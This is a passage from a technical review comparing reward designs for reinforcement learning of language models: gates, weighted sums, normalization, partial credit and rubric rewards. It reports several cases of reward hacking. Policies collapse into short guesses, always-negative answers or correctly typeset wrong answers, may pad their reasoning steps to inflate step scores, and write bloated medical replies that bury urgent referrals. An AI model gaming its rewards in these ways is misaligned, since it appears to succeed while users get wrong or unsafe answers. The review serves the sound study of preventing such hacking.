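Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the $c$ values in the group. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 has $c$ values of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2.

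Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths and tested it on six benchmarks. Averaging their results gives a clear picture of what the gate contributes:

| Training signal | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per solution, always on | 10.0% |
| The same, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, always on | 21.7% |
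| Step-by-step credit, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Both uses of the step scores did better than the verifier alone when gated and worse when not. The paper's headline gain of about 20 per cent is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark. The absolute gain is 3.0 points, most of it from one benchmark, and for a 7-billion-parameter model it is 1.6 points.

The risk is that when every solution in a group is wrong, the step scorer alone determines the update, and no other signal can correct its errors. The update makes some wrong solutions more likely than others, and if the scorer is biased, those solutions will be poorly chosen. Process reward models also tend to be least accurate on hard problems, which are the ones where this gate applies the step scorer.

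Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every $c$ in a group, or multiplying every $c$ by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't protect against inflated scores for individual steps. An extra 0.1 per step adds 1.0 to the first step of a ten-step solution but only 0.3 to the first step of a three-step one, so a policy might gain by spreading its reasoning over more steps.

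In the VeriGate paper's own tests, the method reduced hacking but did not produce more correct answers on the hardest prompts. On problems where every sample had failed, the verifier reward stayed near zero for all methods. A second step scorer, not used in training, gave VeriGate's solutions 0.14 and those of a model trained directly on step scores 0.03. The verifier reward was almost the same for both, at 0.016 and 0.017.

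### When the gate never opens

An ordinary gate has the opposite weakness. If every response fails a pass/fail main reward, the whole group scores zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Verma warns that gating too early on a hard task can therefore stop learning altogether.

Groups in which every sample fails are more common than average accuracy suggests. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a 5 per cent success rate and eight samples per group, 66 per cent of groups have no correct sample. Agrawal and colleagues found that their smaller model produced no correct sample for 45.6 per cent of the prompts in one maths dataset, and for 39.9 per cent even after a full pass of training. Verma nearly stopped a run on competition maths because about 70 per cent of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, although the model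 was learning from the rest.

A gate that stays shut does less harm when the main reward has several levels. In the bug-fixing experiment, the gate almost never opened at the strictest threshold, but the agent still improved because the outcome reward gave different scores to a missing submission, an empty submission and a failing patch.

**Partial credit** creates such levels deliberately. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it solved 3.9 per cent of the time. A pass/fail reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, and a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 per cent. They knew the solution and could choose the right milestones, which is rarely possible across thousands of problems. Even with these milestones,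 a model that they had first trained away from the answer learned to collect about 0.6 in partial credit but never solved the problem.

Partial credit may work best as a temporary measure. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles in an invented language, which it initially failed in all of 128 attempts. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test. After they switched that model to a pass/fail reward, its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. A gated reward could follow the same schedule, giving some of the secondary reward for partial success on the main one at first and requiring full success later, as Verma also recommends.

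Partial credit adds less when the policy already succeeds sometimes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit sped up early learning but didn't improve final performance. Partial credit can also bring back reward hacking among wrong answers. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends pass/fail scoring because its graded reward favoured wrong answers with the right mathematical typesetting, which a model can produce without solving the physics.

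Some step rewards give partial credit only if the model can already reach the right answer. One popular method scores a step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach that answer. If no continuation from any step does, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, confirmed this on a path-finding puzzle that their model never solved. They then had stronger models write the continuations, which produced non-zero scores on half or more of the steps, but the policy's output degenerated into repeated characters. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found that continuations took 91 per cent of all generated tokens, and that a model trained this way finished 14.3 points behind standard GRPO when both used the same number of tokens.

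**Imitation first** means training the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. On the competition problem that Clay and colleagues used, imitation raised the success rate from 3.9 to 26.6 per cent, and reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward then raised it to 85.9 per cent. The test was generous because the model had imitated the solution to that same problem. The bug-fixing agent also first imitated about 3,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, but still solved only 0.2 per cent of issues.

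Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding **easier tasks** to the training data worked where step rewards had failed. In their puzzle, the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. When they mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard version from a pass/fail reward alone. Puzzles that were too easy didn't help. After training with two-branch puzzles, for example, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones and then stopped. Mixing all the difficulty levels together also worked, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right one, but they tested this on only one kind of puzzle and one small model.

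## Gates and weighted sums compared in the same training runs

The most direct comparison of gates and sums is *Multi-Reward Hacking*, in which Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with a gate and with eleven alternatives. They call the gate Trust-Anchored Gating, and its formula is

$$R = R_P \, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With pass/fail rewards and $\lambda = 1$, a response scores 1 if it passes both rewards, 0.5 if it passes only the main one, and 0 otherwise. This is the hard gate from the last section, rescaled to a maximum of 1.

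### Why equal treatment favours the easier reward

Li and colleagues use a small model of training to explain why weighted sums fail. The policy gets a single prompt and chooses among three actions, called idle, shortcut and work here. For maths with a brevity reward, the shortcut is a quick guess and work is a full solution. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Action | Both rewards | Main only | Secondary only | Neither |
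|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Work | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

$\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how reliably work succeeds when it doesn't earn both. The shortcut always earns the secondary reward, but work sometimes earns nothing.

Write $f(R_P, R_A)$ for the rule that combines the rewards. Under a symmetric rule, $f(0,1) = f(1,0)$, and the average rewards differ by

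$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shortcut}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{work}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

This is positive whenever work can fail and the rule gives credit for one reward alone. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, work gives a right answer 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut 10 per cent, but under a plain sum the shortcut averages 1.10 and work 1.01.

Under GRPO, this small gap is enough for the shortcut to take over. A higher reward never lowers a response's advantage, so the shortcut has a higher average advantage than work. Idle responses disappear first. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so once only work and the shortcut remain, one must gain at the other's expense. Work loses because it occasionally fails, and the policy samples the shortcut more and more often. In a simulation that started with 45 per cent work, 5 per cent shortcut and 50 per cent idle, work grew at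 first, but the shortcut's share had reached 99 per cent after 10,235 updates.

The gate sets the value of a short wrong answer to zero, so work now has the higher average, by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$. In the same example with $\lambda = 1$, work averages 0.505 and the shortcut 0.10. From the same starting point, a gated simulation reached 99 per cent work in 395 updates. Li and colleagues prove that work wins from any starting point and any positive $\lambda$, as long as $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below one.

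Both proofs depend on strong assumptions: pass/fail rewards, a single prompt with three actions, and updates that equal their average over all possible groups, which removes sampling noise. The results also describe where training ends up after unlimited time. For some values of $\eta$ and $\rho$, the simulated takeover takes a million updates.

The most important assumption is probably that $\rho$ never changes. Real training makes a model better at maths, and if work becomes fully reliable ($\rho = 1$), the prediction changes to a symmetric rule favouring whichever of the two actions started ahead. So the theory explains why a sum can fail, but whether it fails in a particular run depends on whether the policy learns the task before the shortcut.

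### How normalization erases a small weight

A small weight on the secondary reward doesn't reliably prevent this, because GRPO's normalization can cancel it, as the first section showed. Take a group of four wrong answers, one of them short:

| | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the short answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward of the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
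| Group mean | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.217 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Advantage of the short answer | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |

The short wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73, as large as a lone correct answer would get if correctness were the only reward. The advantage would still be 1.73 with a weight of 0.001.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a formula that covers other groups as well. If $w_k$ is the chosen weight on reward $k$, its effective weight in the advantage is

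$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k \, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group and $\sigma_R$ is that of the total. Rewards that vary more within a group therefore count for more than the designer intended. When every answer is wrong, correctness doesn't vary at all, $\sigma_R$ equals $w_A \sigma_A$, and the effective weight on brevity is 1.

Groups like this are common at the start of training. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B failed all four attempts on 86 per cent of Li and colleagues' held-out maths problems, and Qwen3-4B did so on 92 per cent.

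How small a weight has to be therefore depends on the difficulty of the prompt. Li and colleagues computed the largest safe ratio of secondary to main weight in their three-action model, with $\eta = 0$ and groups of eight:

| Success rate of work, $\rho$ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, starting at 85% work | GRPO, starting at 60% shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
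| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Normalization makes a sum safer on easy prompts and more dangerous on hard ones. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a ratio of 0.11, which would be safe in most of these cases. But at $\rho = 0.2$, even a ratio of 0.001 led to the shortcut from either starting point. A training set with some hard prompts therefore has no weight that is safe for all of them. (This treats each prompt separately. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns on easy prompts could protect it on hard ones, or the reverse.)

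A gate has the same problem in groups where every answer is right. Suppose three correct answers are long and one is short. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and each long answer gets an advantage of −0.58. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 and 1, but the advantages are the same. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that, with a related length reward, correct answers that are longer than average get negative advantages in such groups however weak the penalty is. They drop groups in which every response has the top reward.

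*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) describes the same effect in a different gate. The main reward is +1 if an answer agrees with the majority of the group and −1 if it doesn't. A secondary reward for the shape of the reasoning adds or subtracts at most 0.05, and only for answers in the majority. When the whole group agrees, the weight on the secondary reward approximately cancels, so this reward drives the entire update despite its small size.

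### The training runs

For their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps. They limited responses to 512 tokens and tested the models on 1,498 held-out problems. The main reward was always a match with the known answer. They paired it with one of two secondary rewards:

- **Brief**, for any response under 200 tokens. This is compatible with correctness, since short correct solutions exist.
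- **Negative**, for any final answer below zero. This imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer, so it is nearly incompatible with correctness.

The table gives pass@4, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in four samples. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on the secondary reward during training. Per-reward normalization is MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward before adding them, as *GDPO* does.

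| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Per-reward normalization | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
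| Gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Only the gate stayed close to correctness-only training in all four columns. With the equal sum, models trained on the negative reward almost always gave a negative answer, and models trained on the brief reward wrote answers of about nine tokens with no working.

The collapse into very short answers is less dramatic than it looks, because the 512-token limit probably cut off many of the untrained models' responses before they reached an answer. Those responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens. On the smaller model, nine-token guesses were right 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for the untrained model's responses. The weighted sum therefore prevented most of the learning that would otherwise have taken place, but it didn't leave the models worse than before training, as the negative reward did.

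The 0.9/0.1 sum worked only for the 4B model with the negative reward. On the 1.7B model, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative reward, and every run ended with nearly all answers negative. Lower weights only delayed this. The researchers don't establish why the 4B model avoided it. The 4B model was less accurate than the 1.7B model before training, so its starting success rate can't be the reason, but it may have learned the task faster.

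A run that looks safe may also collapse later in training. Li and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the equal sum with the negative reward. Its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for correctness only.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the equal sum still fell to between 3.6 and 21.2 per cent across the four columns. This fits the theory, in which an equal sum favours the shortcut with or without normalization. Li and colleagues report no run of the 0.9/0.1 sum without the division, which would have been a more informative test because the theory predicts that small weights do help there. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help either, because a weak penalty allowed the collapse and a strong one stopped the model from learning much.

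The Lagrangian method constrained brevity, the secondary reward. It raised the weight on brevity while fewer than half the responses were short. Once most were short, it lowered the weight to zero within about twenty steps, and the model trained on correctness alone from then on but never recovered. A policy that always writes nine tokens doesn't sample any worked solutions, so the correctness reward has none to reinforce. The result shows how hard the collapse is to reverse, but it is little evidence about how a Lagrangian that protects correctness would perform.

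### Why the minimum rule collapsed

The proof about symmetric rules doesn't cover the minimum, which failed for a different reason: it pays nothing for correctness without brevity.

Consider a group with two long correct answers, a short wrong guess, and a short guess that happens to be right:

| Response | Minimum: reward | Minimum: advantage | Gate: reward | Gate: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
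| Long, right | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long, right | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Short, right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.41 |

Taking the minimum penalises the two worked solutions as much as the wrong guess, and reinforces guessing whenever a guess happens to be correct. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of responses were both short and correct, so the policy had few concise solutions to learn from, and guessing was the easier way to raise the reward.

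The models trained on the minimum scored poorly even by that measure. The smaller model gave answers that were both short and correct 12.5 per cent of the time and the larger 20.5 per cent, compared with 16.4 and 33.2 per cent for the gated models. A better policy was available under the minimum, but training converged on guessing before reaching it. Gated training probably reached it because a long correct answer still received some reward, so the model could learn the maths first and shorten its answers later.

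With the negative reward, the minimum could be above zero only on the 5 per cent of problems whose answer is negative. Every response to the other problems got zero, so the policy learned nothing from them. The 1.7B model still improved to 38.7 per cent, presumably because what it learned on those few problems carried over. The 4B model ended up giving negative answers 76 per cent of the time. Giving a negative answer raises the chance of a reward on the few problems where one is possible, and no update discourages it on the rest.

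The minimum did better where the model was already competent. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on easier problems, which the models solved about half the time before training. With a brevity reward for responses under 128 tokens, the minimum kept accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent on both, because the models learned to reason within the limit. This suggests that the rule is safest when responses that meet every criterion are already common. ("Rewards that require every criterion to hold" covers a test of the same idea with rubrics.)

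### What the gate costs

Compared with correctness-only training, the gate shortened responses by 33 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B and 44 per cent on Qwen3-4B, but pass@4 fell by 2.8 and 5.3 points. The drop in accuracy is larger for some other models, and for Qwen3-4B when each problem gets a single attempt. The next table shows single-attempt accuracy with the brief reward for all five models that Li and colleagues trained.

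| Model | Length limit for the reward | Correctness only | Equal sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 tokens | 31.0% | 11.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 tokens | 50.3% | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 tokens | 76.6% | 26–29% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 tokens | 76.6% | 55–62% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 tokens | 70.8% | 57.9% | 66.3% |

With the gate, the two Llama models lost 11 and 14 points, and the larger one did little or no better than with the plain sum. The loss isn't surprising, because a gate rewards a short correct answer more than a long correct one, and some problems need more than 128 tokens of reasoning. Gating prevents rewards for short wrong answers, but training can still shorten solutions until some of them fail.

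Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't reliably reduce the drop in accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4, with no steady trend. This is roughly what the normalization argument implies, because $\lambda$ matters only in groups that mix several levels of reward.

Short wrong answers were also much more common under the gate, although it never rewarded them. They made up 39 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, compared with about 7 per cent after correctness-only training. Most of them probably replaced long wrong answers, since the total share of wrong answers was only slightly higher, at 72 per cent compared with 69. This suggests that brevity learned on problems the model can solve spreads to those it can't. Short wrong answers waste less computation than long ones, but a user who takes a long attempt as a sign of effort would lose that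 signal.

The gate barely reduced correctness when the secondary reward was unrelated to the task. With the negative reward, it matched correctness-only training on all five models. It also did well on programming, where the main reward required a program to pass every test. One secondary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which is possible for some correct programs, and another was for exiting in under 3 milliseconds, which is possible for none.

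| Training reward | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.5 | 32.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Equal sum | 9.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Per-reward normalization | 14.8 | 1.6 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Gate | 35.5 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

These are pass@4 percentages on 185 held-out problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. Average running time fell by 14 per cent on the smaller model and 11 per cent on the larger. But compared with rewarding correctness alone, the gate raised the share of programs that were correct and faster than a human reference solution only on the larger model, from 16.4 to 21.5 per cent. The equal sum reached 20.1 per cent on that model. The correct programs it lost were mostly slow ones.

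All four secondary rewards are artificial, with sharp cutoffs that a policy can meet by doing something trivial. Real secondary rewards, such as a judge's score for clarity, may be harder to satisfy without attempting the task, which would make a weighted sum less risky. The main reward was also unusually hard to game, because it came from matching answers or running tests rather than from a learned score. If the main reward came from a reward model, gating all the other rewards on it would increase what a policy gains by fooling it.

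### Choosing the main reward by policy drift

Using a gate requires deciding which reward comes first, a choice Li and colleagues automate. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and make the reward with the smallest movement the main one. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

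The measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token:

$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D_{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[|y|]}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on reward $k$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $|y|$ is the length of the copy's response in tokens. The calculation samples responses from the copy and compares their probability under the two models. If the copy has learned a trick that the original almost never used, the drift is large. Calculating in the opposite direction means sampling from the original model, which can miss the trick because the original's responses rarely include it.

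The method picked correctness in every setting. Per token, the brief reward moved Qwen3-1.7B 12 times as far as correctness did, and the negative reward moved it 23 times as far. On Qwen3-4B, the ratios were 4.2 for the brief reward and 2.8 for the negative reward. With the forward direction, the method would have picked the brief reward over correctness on Qwen3-4B.

However, small drift doesn't mean that a reward is important. In the three-action model, a fully trained copy has a drift of $-\ln \pi_0(a)$, where $a$ is the action it learned. This depends only on how common the action was at the start. If the original model guessed 60 per cent of the time and worked 10 per cent, the drifts would be 0.5 for guessing and 2.3 for working, and the method would choose the wrong reward. It would probably also wrongly favour a format check that the model already passes, since training on it would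 change almost nothing. A main reward that demands a new skill would cause a lot of drift because the model would have to change to learn it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the real goal.

Dividing drift by response length can also change which reward appears to move the model further. According to the paper, a copy trained on a secondary reward may end up writing nine tokens while a correctness copy writes hundreds. At the measured drifts of 3.47 per token for the secondary reward and 0.29 for correctness, nine tokens give a total of about 31 and 300 tokens about 87, so correctness would have shown the larger drift if it were measured per response.

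Most developers know which reward is their main one and can skip this step. Choosing correctness as the main reward by hand would have produced the same runs, so the gate's results don't depend on the step.

### Evidence from other groups

No other experiment here repeats Trust-Anchored Gating itself, but several compare sums with products, which are close relatives of a gate. The clearest agreement comes from Li, Lou and colleagues, who multiplied the task reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer. At every weight they tried, an added length reward led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward, while the product kept the task reward rising. (Liu and colleagues' sweep of weights in *GDPO* appears in "Length and efficiency rewards paid only for correct answers".)

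A gate and a product can give identical rewards when the underlying reward is pass/fail, but their results differed for chat, where a reward model gives a continuous score. The researchers tested gates that applied the length penalty only when this score was above a cutoff. Every cutoff they tried performed worse than training without any length penalty, and the responses became shorter than the original model's. The product performed as well as ordinary training. They attribute the gates' poor results to the jump in reward at the cutoff, so the success of a hard gate on maths may not carry over to rewards without a natural pass mark.

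Smaller tests also favour gates. *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains a model to control smart homes, reports that overall accuracy fell by 4.62 per cent when a sum replaced a product in which one failure cancels the reward. *SAIL-RL* (2025) also argues for a product in training models that reason about images, because a sum lets a high reward for the final answer make up for poor reasoning. Verma's search agent also improved with a gate, though several planned ablations never finished.

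The main disagreement comes from Girgis and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. The benchmark score is itself a veto: a collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or ignoring a traffic light sets it to zero. On real scenes, the results were:

| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 |
| Equal sum | 0.445 |
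| Equal sum, each reward normalized first | 0.490 |
| Hand-tuned sum, each reward normalized first | 0.623 |
| The veto score itself | 0.612 |
| Lagrangian constraints, each reward normalized first | 0.774 |

The veto beat the equal sums, but training on the benchmark's own score made the model worse. Girgis and colleagues argue that one violation cancels the rest of the signal, so the policy can't learn from an otherwise good plan. The Lagrangian method instead raised the penalty on each violation until the model rarely committed it. This is stronger evidence against a strict veto than against a gate, which keeps the main reward when the secondary one fails.

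Girgis and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian on school maths problems, constraining correctness and format while optimizing for brevity, the reverse of the arrangement that failed for Li and colleagues. On a 7-billion-parameter model it reached 88.7 per cent accuracy at 257 tokens, while *GDPO*'s normalized sum reached 76.8 per cent at 127 tokens. Applying the same constraints to rewards summed before normalization gave only 73.1 per cent, so normalizing each reward first was essential. A changing weight can therefore protect correctness if it responds to falling accuracy and isn't distorted by normalization. The test included neither a gate nor a correctness-only run, so it doesn't show whether the method is better than gating or how much accuracy it loses compared with training on correctness alone.

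## Rewards that require every criterion to hold

A gate protects one main reward, but some tasks have several requirements that all matter. A chat response should be both helpful and harmless, and advice to a patient can fail in many ways. A conjunctive reward gives credit only when every requirement holds. The strictest version, the minimum rule, collapsed in Li and colleagues' maths runs because few responses met both criteria at first. Designs for open-ended tasks usually soften the rule, apply it within small groups of criteria, or limit it to the few criteria that matter most.

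### A soft AND for reward models

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a common basis for training reward models. It assumes that the chance of people preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

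$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response counts as good on a property if it would beat a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Let $z_i$ be the response's score on property $i$ minus the reference's score, so that $\sigma(z_i)$ is the chance that the response is good on that property. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the response is fixed, the chance that it is good on all of them is a product, and taking the logarithm gives a sum:

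$$u(y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma(z_i) = \ln P(\text{good on every property})$$

The logarithm is there because training penalizes moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{u}$, which here equals the chance that the response is good on every property.

The slope of $\ln \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, so a small improvement on a property raises the reward in proportion to the chance that the response is not yet good on it. The table shows how much one more point of raw score adds. In a plain sum, it would add 1 in every row.

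| Score relative to the reference | Chance of being good | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.92 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.38 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.08 |
| +4 | 98% | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues compare two responses. One has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two properties, and the other has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Each response's raw scores add up to 4.39, so a plain sum rates them equally. With the log-sigmoid, the totals are −0.21 and −0.81, and training raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8. The logit in Llama 2's reward enlarges differences at the top of the scale, which the log-sigmoid shrinks.

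The transformation limits compensation only above the reference. Well below it, $\ln \sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so two failing rewards still trade off nearly one for one. A response that falls short by 5 points on one property and 1 on the other gets −6.32, while one that falls short by 3 on both gets −6.10. Unlike with the minimum, improving either property raises the reward from the start. The choice of reference also matters a lot, because lowering it for one property makes that property count as satisfied sooner and shifts training towards the other.

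Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. They compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. The log-sigmoid sum won more often in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 191, and in reinforcement learning at every distance from the starting model. The gap was widest at large distances, where the raw sum's results got worse.

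There is little reward hacking close to the starting model, so the gain there probably comes from requiring every criterion to hold. Further away, flattening the top of the reward scale also removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model. In runs with a single reward, training on raw scores led the policy to write lists and tell people to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both habits. Both parts of the transformation seem necessary. On helpfulness, subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a meaningful reference did worse than the raw score. The larger reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

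### What a weighted rubric score pays for

A rubric has many more criteria than this, and usually a judge gives each one a pass or a fail. With verdicts $s_i$ and weights $w_i$, negative for things to avoid, the standard score is

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Rubrics often label some criteria as essential, but a weighted sum only lowers the score of a response that misses one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for writing rubrics that sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and defines Essential criteria as those whose "omission invalidates the response". Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion with weight 5 and five others with weight 3 each. A response that misses only the essential criterion scores 0.75, while a response that meets it and three of the others scores 0.70.

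When the judge gives continuous scores, a criterion's weight only partly determines its effect on the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the judge's average score when the criterion holds minus its average score when it doesn't. Some criteria have much larger gains than others, and these change the total more at the same weight. Rescaling every criterion to the same gain removes this imbalance, but it made the ranking of responses worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because the rescaling magnified the noise in criteria with small gains.

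Reducing each score to a pass or a fail was much worse, at 31.4 per cent, because it produces many ties. Fan and colleagues instead clip each criterion's score between typical low and high values for the group. Like the log-sigmoid, this limits how far one extreme score can outweigh the others, but the clipped scores are still added together, so many small successes can outweigh one important failure.

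### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps of GRPO with a summed rubric reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

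Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote about four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two language-model judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent.

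The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For triage, these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the response complies with everything in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group regardless of the rest of the response, such as delaying urgent care. A language model groups the criteria once, before training, and rewrites each group as a single description. During training, the judge reads that description and returns one verdict for the group.

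The effect on incentives is easiest to see when $p_i$, the probability that the policy complies with criterion $i$, rises by an amount $\delta$. If compliance with each criterion is independent, the expected reward then rises by

$$\delta \times \frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \times P_{\text{rest}}$$

where $W$ is the total weight of all the groups and $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability that the policy complies with every other criterion in the same group.

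With twelve equally weighted criteria in four groups of three, a policy might meet two easy criteria in one group 90 per cent of the time and a critical one 30 per cent of the time. Under a plain sum, raising any of these three probabilities by ten points adds 0.008 to the expected reward. Under the grouped reward, the same increase adds 0.020 for the critical criterion and 0.007 for an easy one, so the policy gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often. If it meets each of the three only 20 per cent of the time, however, a ten-point increase on any of them adds just 0.001, which gives the policy little to learn from.

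The same logic appears in the first section's edits to an untrained model's answers, where the change in reward was recorded out of 100.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the critical recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping but did not increase the reward for including the critical recommendation. This is probably because many of these answers already failed the relevant group, so deleting the recommendation could not lower their reward further. A conjunction protects an important criterion only when the response meets the others in its group.

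### What the controls show

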